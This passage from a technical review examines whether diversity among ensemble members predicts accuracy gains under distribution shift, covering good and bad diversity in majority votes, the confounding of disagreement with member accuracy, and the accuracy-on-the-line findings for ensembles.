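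A gain that can be computed without labels is not necessarily larger. The geometric mean of the probabilities has a lower log loss than their arithmetic mean if the picture shows a cat (0.29 against 0.36) but a higher one if it shows a dog (1.39 against 1.20). Wood and colleagues do not claim that the geometric mean works better in practice.

Their general point is that a diversity term is label-free only when the combination rule matches the loss. Squared loss matches the ordinary average, log loss matches the rescaled geometric mean, and mixing these pairs breaks the identity. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, for example, cites Wood and colleagues for an extension of the identity to the log score, but defines its ensemble as the ordinary average. The ensemble's log score still can't be worse than the forecasters' average score, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome.

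### Accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so it can fall while the Brier score improves. Suppose three members of an ensemble give the true class of a binary task probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong although two of its three members are right. Its Brier score is still 0.11 better than the members' average score, which equals the variance of their probabilities summed over both classes.

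Majority voting would give the right answer here, but no label-free formula gives its gain either. If two members predict cat and one predicts dog, the vote is cat. When the picture shows a cat, the vote is right and the average member accuracy is 2/3, so voting gains 1/3. When it shows a dog, the vote is wrong and the average member accuracy is 1/3, so voting loses 1/3. The predictions are identical in both cases, so no number computed from them alone can equal the gain. Wood and colleagues proved this for every combination rule.

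The effect can be large over a whole test set. Each of the three ensembles below has three members and classifies ten inputs in a binary task. Every member classifies six correctly.

| Number of inputs on which | Ensemble C | Ensemble D | Ensemble E |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three members are right | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| two are right | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| one is right | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| none is right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
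| **Majority-vote accuracy** | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** |

In all three ensembles, the members split two against one on six of the ten inputs. Two of the three pairs of members disagree on each split input, so each ensemble's disagreement rate is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

Choosing another pairwise measure would not help. If each member is the odd one out equally often, then for any two members in all three ensembles, both are right on four inputs, both are wrong on two, and only one is right on the other four. The Q statistic, the error correlation and double fault are therefore the same for all three ensembles. Of the ten measures that Kuncheva and Whitaker compared, only coincident failure diversity differs between them, with values of 0.75, 0.64 and 0.50, but it requires labels.

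The three ensembles come from a shorter list than Kuncheva and Whitaker's 563. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues found 28 ways in which three members can each be right on six of ten inputs, with vote accuracies from 40% to 90%. The expected vote accuracy for three independent members is 64.8%. Twelve of the 28 combinations beat that, eleven matched a single member's 60%, and five did worse than a single member. Q averaged −0.12 in the twelve that beat 64.8% and 0.29 in the other sixteen, but its values were widely scattered in both groups. These counts don't show how often voting fails in practice, because Kuncheva and colleagues did not know which combinations real classifiers are likely to produce.

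### Good and bad diversity

Ensembles C and E have equally accurate members that disagree equally often, but in C the majority is right on every split input and in E it is always wrong. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, turned this difference into a formula for binary tasks:

vote error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the share of all individual votes that go against a correct majority, and bad diversity is the share that goes against a wrong one.

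| | Ensemble C | Ensemble D | Ensemble E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member error | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Good diversity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bad diversity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Vote error** | **0.2** | **0.4** | **0.6** |

Brown and Kuncheva explain the formula in terms of wasted votes. In an ensemble of three, two correct votes are enough for a majority, so a third correct vote on the same input is wasted. It would have been more useful on an input where only one member was right. A single correct vote against two wrong ones is also wasted. Good diversity is high when few correct votes are beyond what a majority needs, and bad diversity is high when many correct votes are outvoted.

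Counting errors also shows how much voting can help or harm. Three members that are each wrong on four inputs make 12 errors in total. The vote is wrong only when at least two members are wrong, so it can be wrong on at most six inputs, as in Ensemble E. In the best case, all three members are wrong on one input and only one member is wrong on each of the other nine, so the vote is right on those nine.

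For an odd number of members, M, the largest possible error of a majority vote is 2M / (M + 1) times the average member error, capped at 1. This factor is 1.5 for three members and approaches 2 as the ensemble grows. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives a consistent general bound, that a majority vote can be worse than its average member but never has more than twice the average error.

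Separating good diversity from bad requires labels, but measuring their total does not, since the total is only how often members differ from the vote. With more than two classes, a member that votes against a wrong majority may also be wrong, so bad diversity counts only the outvoted members that were right.

Distribution shift could therefore reverse the effect of disagreement. The same three networks could behave like Ensemble C on ID data and like Ensemble E on OOD data. Their disagreement rate would be 0.4 and each member's accuracy 60% on both, but the accuracy of the vote would fall from 80% to 40%. This is an extreme case, and the formula does not show how close real networks come to it.

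Brown and Kuncheva also ran a simulation that used straight lines as classifiers for a square whose two classes formed a tilted chessboard pattern. They drew ensembles of up to 1,001 lines from two pools, one of random lines that were barely better than guessing and the other of the most accurate quarter of a larger random set. Ensembles from the weaker pool improved more over their individual members but made more errors than those from the stronger pool. Small ensembles from the weaker pool also varied more in both good and bad diversity, so some did very well and others very badly.

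*Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), a particle physics paper, uses the same decomposition to explain why combining models does not guarantee an improvement, even when labels are available for training.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* tested all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 language models on multiple-choice questions. In every group, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right, yet the majority vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of groups. The figure rose to 18.71% when half the questions were used to pick the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote. The best member is harder to beat than the average one, so these figures don't mean that voting usually harms accuracy, but they do show that members can get different questions right without majority voting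 beating the best of them. Groups with more disagreement tended to have smaller gains, though this pattern was closely tied to the models' accuracy.

### One term among several

Even for the Brier score, where variance equals the gain from averaging (the Jensen gap), a change that increases diversity can make the ensemble worse. Extra diversity helps only if the gap grows by more than the members' average loss does. If the gap rises from 0.05 to 0.08 while the average loss rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the ensemble's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.27. Attempts to raise diversity in training can have this problem because they often make the individual networks less accurate.

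Krogh and Vedelsby encountered this problem in their first experiment. They trained five small networks on 200 examples of a simple step-shaped function, withholding a different set of examples from each network. They expected this to increase disagreement more than it increased the networks' errors. But the ensemble's error was the same whether they withheld 40 examples per network or none, and in other set-ups withholding examples could raise or lower the error.

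Wood and colleagues explain such results by splitting the members' loss further:

expected ensemble loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

"Expected" means averaged over repeated training runs. Noise is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. Bias is the additional loss from a member's typical prediction over many runs. Variance here measures how much one member's prediction changes from run to run, whereas earlier it measured how much the members of one ensemble differ. Diversity is the members' expected deviation from the ensemble's prediction, which for squared loss is the variance between members. Diversity always lowers the total if bias and variance stay fixed, but few changes to an ensemble leave them fixed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, includes the same warning.

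For example, the members of a deep ensemble trained on a fixed dataset differ only in their random starting weights and data order, so they are independent draws from the same training procedure. If V is the variance of one member's predictions across training runs, the diversity of an ensemble of M members under squared loss is (1 − 1/M)V, and the variance that remains after averaging is V/M. Suppose a new training procedure doubles V from 0.10 to 0.20 without changing the bias. In an ensemble of five, diversity doubles from 0.08 to 0.16, but expected loss rises by 0.02 because averaging removes only four-fifths of the added variance.

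Wood and colleagues show that when the combination rule matches the loss, combining members of the same type reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged, and the members' diversity can't exceed their average variance. Combining members of different types can also reduce bias.

Extra randomness can still improve an ensemble. Wood and colleagues compared bagged decision trees with random forests, which add a random choice of features each time a tree splits the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, individual random-forest trees varied more, and small forests did worse than bagging. Large forests did better because the benefit from diversity outweighed the extra variance. Combining 20 trees reduced the error rate by about 14.5% in random forests and about 9% in bagging. Trees that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, and choosing features at random weakens that tendency.

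How well diversity predicts the gain therefore depends on what differs between the ensembles. Wood and colleagues measured diversity on validation data and compared it with the gain in accuracy on a test set. When they varied only the number of networks in an ensemble, diversity explained 99.8% of the variation in the gain for small neural networks (r² = 0.998) and 99.2% for larger ones. Adding members doesn't change the average bias or variance, so only diversity could account for the improvement. But the larger networks were less diverse than the small ones and more accurate overall.

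They then kept the number of members at ten and varied the depth of bagged decision trees, which changes bias and variance too. The r² fell to 0.59. Neither experiment involved a distribution shift, so changing the members themselves was enough to weaken the relation between diversity and the gain in accuracy.

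## Comparing ID diversity scores with accuracy under shift

Few studies directly test, across many ensembles, whether those with more diversity on ID data gain more accuracy on OOD data. Most comparisons measure both diversity and gain on the same dataset. In the clearest direct test, ensembles whose members disagreed more on ID data tended to gain less under shift. A likely reason is that the networks differed widely in accuracy, and inaccurate networks disagree a lot.

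### 364 ensembles from 14 networks

Rosales and colleagues trained 14 ImageNet classifiers and combined them into all 364 possible ensembles of three. The classifiers had very different designs. Three were versions of ResNeXt, a large convolutional network, and two were versions of SqueezeNet, a very small one. The others were three small vision transformers, two ResNet50s trained partly without labels, two networks designed by automated search, and two subnetworks taken from a larger trained network.

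Each ensemble averaged its members' raw scores. Rosales and colleagues measured two kinds of diversity on ImageNet's standard validation images: correctness disagreement (the share of images that exactly one of two members gets right) and the variance of the members' pixel attributions. They compared both measures with the ensemble's accuracy minus that of its most accurate member.

They first calculated this gain on the same validation pictures. Ensembles with more correctness disagreement tended to gain less, while those with more attribution variance tended to gain more. The trends were similar when the ensembles took a majority vote instead of averaging scores, but with voting, the vast majority of ensembles were less accurate than their best member.

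The direct test used the same ID diversity scores but calculated the gain on five other datasets. One was ImageNetV2, which Rosales and colleagues count as ID data. The other four were corrupted versions of ImageNet, which they call plasma, checkerboard, waterdrop and lines. The lines corruption reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet50 from 75.9% to 35.0%.

Disagreement on ID data again predicted the gain poorly, and the relation was negative. Attribution variance was a better predictor, but under corruption the gain was more strongly related to the members' average accuracy on the ID validation images than to either diversity measure. Many ensembles were again less accurate than their best member. The paper shows trend lines without correlation coefficients, so readers can rank the three predictors but can't estimate how much they differ.

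A smaller comparison in the same paper concerns whether ensembles keep their order of diversity when the data shift. It involved three ensembles of three networks. Rosales and colleagues trained one to use different pixels and another to make different predictions, and gave the third a mix of architectures. They scored how widely the members' predicted classes were spread, from 0 when all members agree up to 1. These are the scores for wrongly classified pictures:

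| Ensemble | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Plasma | Checkerboard | Waterdrop | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to use different pixels | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Trained to predict differently | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Mixed architectures | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The first two ensembles have identical scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the ensemble trained to predict differently scores higher on all four corruptions. For correctly classified pictures, the ensemble trained to use different pixels is narrowly the most diverse on ImageNet (0.13 against 0.12 for mixed architectures), but the mixed ensemble is the most diverse on the other five datasets. Three ensembles are too few to show how often rankings change like this. The ensembles also differed in accuracy, so the scores for wrongly classified pictures weren't all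 computed on the same pictures.

### A pool of nearly equal networks

Rosales and colleagues also built 165 three-member ensembles from 11 subnetworks of a single large network. The subnetworks had different widths and depths but similar numbers of parameters, and the members' average accuracy was between about 76.2% and 76.6% in every ensemble. For ensembles from the pool of 14 separately designed networks, that average ranged from roughly 60% to 75%.

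Among the subnetworks, both diversity measures had a strong positive relation to the gain over the best member, but the gains were tiny. They were below 0.04% according to the text, though the plot's vertical axis extends to 0.005, or half a percentage point. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 0.04 percentage points is 20 images and half a point is 250. Rosales and colleagues attribute the small gains to the subnetworks sharing weights and being trained together, which limits how much they can differ.

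The change from a negative to a positive relation suggests that member accuracy matters but doesn't prove it, because the pools also differ in how the networks were designed and trained. The subnetwork experiment used only ImageNet itself, so it doesn't show whether the positive relation would hold under shift.

In *Deep ensemble diversity and robustness on classification tasks*, Mariet (2022) found that several diversity measures correlated with better performance on classification tasks, and that a measure derived from a generalised bias-variance decomposition correlated strongly with ensemble loss. On OOD tasks, diversity still correlated with ensemble loss, but less strongly.

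Both results can be true because they concern different outcomes. Mariet compared diversity with the ensemble's own loss, while Rosales and colleagues compared it with the ensemble's gain in accuracy over its best member. Mariet's result directly supports choosing ensembles by their ID diversity only if the diversity scores came from ID data.

### Why weak members look diverse

The disagreement rate of two networks can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two networks with 5% error each can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, but two with 30% error each can disagree on up to 60%.

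Actual disagreement usually grows with the error rate too. If two networks err independently, each with error rate e, their correctness disagreement is 2e(1 − e), which is 9.5% when e is 5% and 42% when e is 30%. The weaker pair gets a much higher score, although the errors are independent in both pairs.

A difference in accuracy also creates disagreement. If N₁₀ and N₀₁ again count the inputs that only the first or only the second network gets right, the difference between their accuracies is (N₁₀ − N₀₁) / N, so

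correctness disagreement = (N₁₀ + N₀₁) / N ≥ |difference in accuracy|

A network with 90% accuracy and one with 60% accuracy must have a correctness disagreement of at least 30%. It is exactly 30% when the weaker network is right only on inputs that the stronger one also gets right. The weaker network then can't correct any of the stronger one's mistakes, yet the pair has a much higher diversity score than two independent networks with 5% error.

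Using the best member as the baseline can make the problem worse, because

gain over best member = gain over average member − (best accuracy − average accuracy)

Combining strong and weak networks increases the term in brackets, which reduces the gain over the best member. Mixing them also tends to increase disagreement. When ensembles are drawn from a pool of networks with mixed accuracy, high disagreement can therefore coincide with low gains even if diversity itself does no harm.

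Suppose a pool contains networks with 90% accuracy and networks with 60% accuracy, all of which make independent errors on a task with two classes. Three-member ensembles from this pool give the following results with majority voting:

| Accuracy of the members | Correctness disagreement | Accuracy of the vote | Gain over average member | Gain over best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 18% | 97.2% | +7.2 points | +7.2 points |
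| 90%, 90%, 60% | 34% | 91.8% | +11.8 points | +1.8 points |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 44% | 79.2% | +9.2 points | −10.8 points |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 48% | 64.8% | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |

Ensemble accuracy falls steadily as disagreement rises. The rank correlation between disagreement and gain is −0.4 whether gain is measured against the average member or the best one, but the baseline changes which ensembles seem to benefit. The two that mix strong and weak networks gain the most over their average member and the least over their best.

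Now suppose that every network in the pool has 80% accuracy, and that ensembles differ only in how much their members' errors overlap. These are three possible ensembles, tested on 100 inputs:

| Inputs all three get wrong | Inputs two get wrong | Inputs one gets wrong | Correctness disagreement | Accuracy of the vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 12 | 10% | 83% | +3 points |
| 8 | 6 | 24 | 20% | 86% | +6 points |
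| 2 | 9 | 36 | 30% | 89% | +9 points |

Here disagreement and gain rise together, and the baseline makes no difference because the members are equally accurate. Equal accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that gain rises with disagreement. It rises here because, in all three ensembles, the majority is right on four-fifths of the inputs that split the members. If that share varied, ensembles with the same disagreement could have very different gains, as Ensembles C, D and E did in the previous section.

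An older theory of software reliability includes a related condition. Rosales and colleagues based their hopes for diverse designs on a model by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, which considers programs written by two different methods, A and B. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a program written by method A fails on input x, and define θ_B(x) in the same way. For one program chosen at random from each method, averaging over inputs gives

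P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independent programs would. In the model, a design method can reduce shared failures this way only if, among other conditions, neither method is better than the other. A pool that mixes strong and weak networks doesn't meet this condition. Rosales and colleagues accordingly suggest that a good network may not benefit from a weaker partner, because their failures are not negatively correlated.

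### Controlling for accuracy among language models

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* examines this confounding in more detail than the image experiments do. It tested 30 language models on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. The main analysis used the 356 questions that every model answered in a readable format. For all 31,900 groups of two to four models, it compared five diversity measures with the majority vote's gain over the best member.

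Four of the measures appeared earlier: correctness disagreement, double fault (errors that both members make), the Jaccard similarity of errors, and strict diversity (errors that at least one member makes). The fifth, focal diversity, is calculated on the questions a given member fails and is higher when the other members tend to answer them correctly.

The members' accuracy explained much of the variation in these scores. For groups of three, the members' best and average accuracy together accounted for 99% of the variation in the ranking by strict diversity, 92% by disagreement, 86% by double fault, 56% by Jaccard similarity and 45% by focal diversity.

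The audit then calculated rank correlations with the gain, with and without controls for accuracy. To control for accuracy, it ranked the groups on every quantity and removed the part of each ranking that a linear formula could predict from the accuracy rankings. It then correlated what was left. These are the results for the 4,060 groups of three:

| Measure | No control | Controlling for best member's accuracy | Controlling for best and average accuracy |
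|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.65 | −0.80 | +0.34 |
| Correctness disagreement | −0.67 | −0.74 | +0.29 |
| Focal diversity | −0.54 | −0.53 | +0.05 |
| Jaccard similarity of errors | +0.54 | +0.53 | −0.23 |
| Double fault | −0.45 | −0.82 | −0.43 |

Without controls, the correlations suggest that disagreement hurts accuracy under shift and that shared errors help. Controlling for only the best member's accuracy makes the correlation for disagreement more negative, because among ensembles with equally accurate best members, those with more disagreement tend to have weaker other members. Adding the members' average accuracy as a control makes the correlation positive.

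However, the positive correlation is not strong evidence for disagreement, because its size and sign depended on which models were in the pool and how the audit controlled for accuracy. The correlation for strict diversity was similarly unstable. It fell from +0.34 to +0.09 when the control allowed for nonlinear effects, and to about zero in a smaller pool of 16 models.

Double fault was the only measure whose correlation with the gain kept the same sign across these controls. Groups whose members shared more errors gained less, as expected with majority voting. The correlation was −0.47 with the nonlinear control and −0.55 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But it was close to zero among nine models from Chinese developers, and much weaker on hard questions (about −0.2) than on easy ones (about −0.8). To avoid circularity, the audit used half of the models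 to decide which questions were hard and the other half to form the groups.

The results for disagreement and double fault are not independent evidence, because among groups with exactly the same average accuracy, more disagreement always means less double fault, as noted earlier. The two correlations differ in size after the control because the audit used rankings, which don't preserve this exact relation.

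The audit tested whether a score calculated on some questions predicts the gain on others. It repeatedly split the 356 questions into random halves, calculated double fault on one half and used it to predict which groups of three would beat their best member on the other. Given one group that beat its best member and one that did not, the double-fault score would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Double fault also requires labels, unlike measures based on predictions alone.

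The audit did not test any distribution shift, and the prediction was weak even though both halves of the questions came from the same sample. It also studied language models that vote, so its correlations may not apply to image classifiers that average probabilities. It does show that the sign of a correlation between diversity and gain can depend on whether the analysis controls for accuracy.

### What a sound test needs

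Someone choosing an ensemble usually knows its members' ID accuracies, so a diversity score is useful only if it adds to what those accuracies already predict. To test this, one of the audit's checks grouped ensembles into matched sets with the same best accuracy and with average accuracies within about one percentage point of each other. These sets included 3,551 of the 4,060 three-member ensembles, and the correlation between double fault and the gain within them averaged −0.51.

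Under shift, it matters whether researchers match ID or OOD accuracy. Two of the individual networks that Rosales and colleagues tested had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 75.3% for a ResNet50 trained partly without labels and 74.8% for an EfficientNet. On the pictures with lines, their accuracies were 21.8% and 51.1%. ID accuracy often tracks OOD accuracy, as the next section explains, but matching this pair on ID accuracy would leave them badly matched on the shifted data.

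Comparing ensembles whose members have similar ID accuracy shows whether diversity helps when only ID data is available. Matching the members' OOD accuracy instead shows whether the gain comes from how their errors combine, but this can't be done until the shift has occurred. A study that reports both comparisons can distinguish gains from members complementing one another from gains due to members being more accurate under shift.

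The measured gain also depends on the baseline. In the invented pool of mixed accuracy, changing the baseline from the average member to the best member turned a gain of 9.2 points into a loss of 10.8. A study that uses the best member should state which data identified it. Before a shift, one can only pick the network that does best on ID data, and a different network may be best on OOD data. Using OOD labels to pick the best member therefore compares the ensemble with a network that nobody could have known to choose in advance. Studies should also report the ensemble's own OOD accuracy alongside any gain, because an ensemble can improve greatly on weak members and still be inaccurate.

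The number of ensembles can overstate the amount of evidence. The 364 ensembles are far from independent, because each of the 14 networks appears in 78 of them. At least one of the two SqueezeNets appears in 144, or about 40%. If these small networks are among the weakest, they could account for much of a trend across the whole pool. The audit had the same problem with its overlapping groups of language models, so it didn't report significance tests that treat each group as a separate observation. Instead, it checked how the results changed when it removed individual models or drew random subsets of the pool.

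A test also needs several kinds of shift. *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) is a useful example of this design, although it addresses a different question. Zhou and Lin combined five regression models and tested whether weighting them differently in different regions of the input space improves on the best fixed set of weights. They used 12 combinations of dataset and shift, including changes over time and between places, and counted each combination as one observation, however many times they repeated the training.

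Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and the gain from regional weights was only +0.02. Zhou and Lin measured disagreement on the shifted data, so this is not a test of ID diversity. They also estimated the gain directly by fitting the weights on part of a small labeled sample of the shifted data and testing them on the rest. This estimate had a correlation of +0.98 with the gain on separate test data.

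They fixed their method and recorded their predictions in advance for seven of the 12 combinations. Their predictions were wrong for two of the first group of five. When they added four more combinations, the correlation for the direct estimate fell from +0.98 to +0.83, with one large error on a dataset of online news. A study with fewer shifts could easily have missed that case.

The image experiment by Rosales and colleagues covers a narrower range. All of its test sets use ImageNet classes, and its four corruptions change how the pictures look but not which objects belong to which class. None of them tests what happens when a feature that predicted the label in training stops doing so. Members that all rely on that feature could disagree about other details on ID data and still fail together under such a shift.

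## Why ensemble accuracy under shift follows in-distribution accuracy

For many distribution shifts, a classifier's ID accuracy predicts its OOD accuracy very well, and this holds for ensembles too. An ensemble usually does better under shift than its members, but no better than a single network with the same ID accuracy. The ensemble's ID accuracy already reflects any benefit from diversity, so a separate diversity score adds little to the prediction. This pattern doesn't hold for some shifts, including several that involve shortcuts.

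### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For many shifts, the points formed a nearly straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line.

The line is straightest when both axes use a probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The fitted line is then

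Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted this line to the neural networks in Miller's collection. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, they found a = 0.842 and b = −0.216. To find the expected CIFAR-10.1 accuracy of a network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10:

1. Convert the ID accuracy: Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28.
2. Apply the line: 0.842 × 1.28 − 0.216 = 0.86.
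3. Convert back: Φ(0.86) = 0.806, or about 80.6%.

A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should get about 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Five more points of in-distribution accuracy correspond to about seven more points of out-of-distribution accuracy.

Miller and colleagues report a close fit, with an R² of 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, 0.991 for CINIC-10, 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training data. Training for longer, changing a network's size or using as little as 1% of the training data changed models' accuracy but left them on the CIFAR-10 line.

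They also give a simple mathematical model in which such a line appears. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to parallel to any given boundary, so the push changes few predictions. What remains affects every classifier in the same way:

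Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

The same argument applies to an ensemble. Averaging the raw scores of several flat-boundary classifiers gives another flat-boundary classifier. If the members' training data contain no information about the direction of the push, their average has none either, so the ensemble falls on the same line however much its members differ. Real images and networks are far more complicated, and the model doesn't produce the negative intercepts of the measured lines. But it shows how averaging can improve accuracy under shift without changing how ID and OOD accuracy are related.

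### Effective robustness

A high OOD accuracy may only reflect a high ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it also started ten points higher. To separate the two effects, they define

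effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy expected from ID accuracy

where the expected value comes from a line fitted to ordinary models. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-10.1 would have an effective robustness of 90 − 87.9 = 2.1 points. Taori and colleagues call the plain improvement in OOD accuracy over the original model relative robustness.

An ensemble can have relative robustness without effective robustness. Suppose four networks each have 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and averaging their predictions raises this to 95%. If the networks and the ensemble all stay on the line, the networks get 83.3% on CIFAR-10.1 and the ensemble gets 87.9%. The ensemble gains 4.6 points under shift, more than its 3 points on ID data, yet its effective robustness is zero. A larger gain on OOD data than on ID data is therefore not evidence that diversity gives special protection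 against shift.

Few methods produce much effective robustness. In tests of 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture improved accuracy under shift little beyond what the higher ID accuracy would predict. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, but even this did not always help. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, while a network trained on 300 million images from another collection had −0.23 points.

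### Ensembles and single networks share a line

Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles have effective robustness. They reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller's collection and 78 ImageNet networks from Taori's. They also trained five copies of each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and collected five copies of each of three ImageNet architectures. For each architecture, they formed five ensembles of four networks by leaving out one copy at a time.

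The ensembles overlapped with the single networks on both CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2. If diversity gave extra protection, the ensembles should have been above the line for single networks. The paper's text gives correlations above 0.84 for all the fitted lines, and coefficients that differ by at most 1% between single networks and ensembles.

Those coefficients are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are probably intercepts, and two lines with similar intercepts can have different slopes. For classification error, they are 0.029 for single networks and 0.039 for ensembles on CINIC-10, and 0.105 and 0.101 on ImageNetV2, so "1%" means a difference of 0.01. If the ImageNetV2 values were slopes, ten points of improvement on ImageNet would bring only about one point on ImageNetV2, but the two accuracies rise at nearly the same rate.

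The fits are more convincing. On ImageNetV2, a single line through 93 networks and 274 ensembles has an R² of 0.995, about the same as separate lines for the networks (0.994) and the ensembles (0.995). On CINIC-10, the shared line has an R² of 0.853, compared with 0.883 for the networks alone and 0.848 for the ensembles alone. This looser fit could hide a small advantage for either group. It is looser partly because Abe and colleagues used plain error rates instead of a probit or similar scale. Their table for CIFAR-10.1 repeats the CINIC-10 numbers exactly, which suggests a copying error.

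The accuracies they list for individual models allow a rough check on CIFAR-10.1. The expected values below come from the line Baek and colleagues fitted.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, expected | CIFAR-10.1, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four ResNet-18s | 94.3% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Ensemble of four VGG-11s | 93.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| One WideResNet-18 | 92.8% | 84.4% | 84.6% |

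Neither ensemble is above the line. With about 2,000 test images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so only the VGG-11 ensemble's shortfall is clearly larger than sampling error.

Abe and colleagues found the same overlap for log loss and the Brier score. It persisted under severe corruptions of ImageNet, where even single networks deviated from a clear linear trend. The one exception was on CIFAR-10.1, where ensembles had some effective robustness in expected calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. But ID and OOD calibration error were only weakly related even for single networks, so there was no reliable trend against which to measure that robustness.

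Ensembles still help under shift. On both ID and OOD data, averaging the members' predictions improves on their average Brier score by exactly the variance of those predictions, so diversity makes the ensemble better than its average member. But a single network that matched the ensemble's ID performance would have improved by the same amount under shift.

The experiment compares ensembles as a group with single networks as a group, so it doesn't directly test whether, among ensembles with equal ID accuracy, the more diverse ones do slightly better on OOD data. On ImageNetV2 the points are so close to the line that any such effect must be small. The points are farther from the line on CINIC-10, so the effect could be larger there.

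### Mixed architectures

The members of a deep ensemble may be too alike to fail on different inputs. Rosales and colleagues argue that developing systems separately isn't enough unless something enforces different design choices. In deep learning, those choices come from the architecture, the data and the optimisation method. Of these, a deep ensemble varies only the order of the data.

Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles with mixed architectures. They sorted the existing networks into groups with similar ID accuracy and picked four at random from a group, so an ensemble could combine quite different designs without mixing strong and weak members. These ensembles still fell on the same line, as did three methods that use less computation by imitating an ensemble within one network. One of these, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network each time it makes a prediction.

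This answers part of the objection, because different architectures alone did not give effective robustness, even among members of similar accuracy. But all the members learnt from much the same training data, and random selection doesn't favour networks with complementary failures. An ensemble chosen or trained to meet the conditions of the Littlewood-Miller model might behave differently. The later section on pretrained models describes some ensembles that do lie above the line.

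### Why members disagree more on OOD data

Abe and colleagues found higher variance on OOD data, but nearly all of the increase disappeared when they compared inputs on which the members were equally uncertain.

Their comparison uses an identity that holds for every input, with uncertainty again measured as 1 − Σ_c p_c²:

ensemble uncertainty = variance between members + average member uncertainty

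In the earlier example, two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference between the ensemble's uncertainty and the members' average, 0.08, is the variance.

Average variance can rise under shift even if it stays the same at every level of member uncertainty. Suppose it is 0.01 on inputs where the members are confident and 0.10 on inputs where they are unsure, for both ID and OOD data. If the members are unsure about 10% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, the overall averages are

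ID: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019

OOD: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.046

Variance more than doubles, but only because there are more difficult inputs.

In the two cases that Abe and colleagues present in most detail, variance differed by about 1% between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data at the same level of uncertainty. The difference was larger in a few cases, such as an ensemble of DenseNet-169 networks on CIFAR-10 images with severe noise, but these larger differences followed no consistent pattern across architectures or datasets.

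In the same comparison, a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain away from its training data, had much higher variance on OOD inputs even when the other source of uncertainty was held fixed. An extra rise in variance is therefore possible in principle, but the deep ensembles mostly didn't show one.

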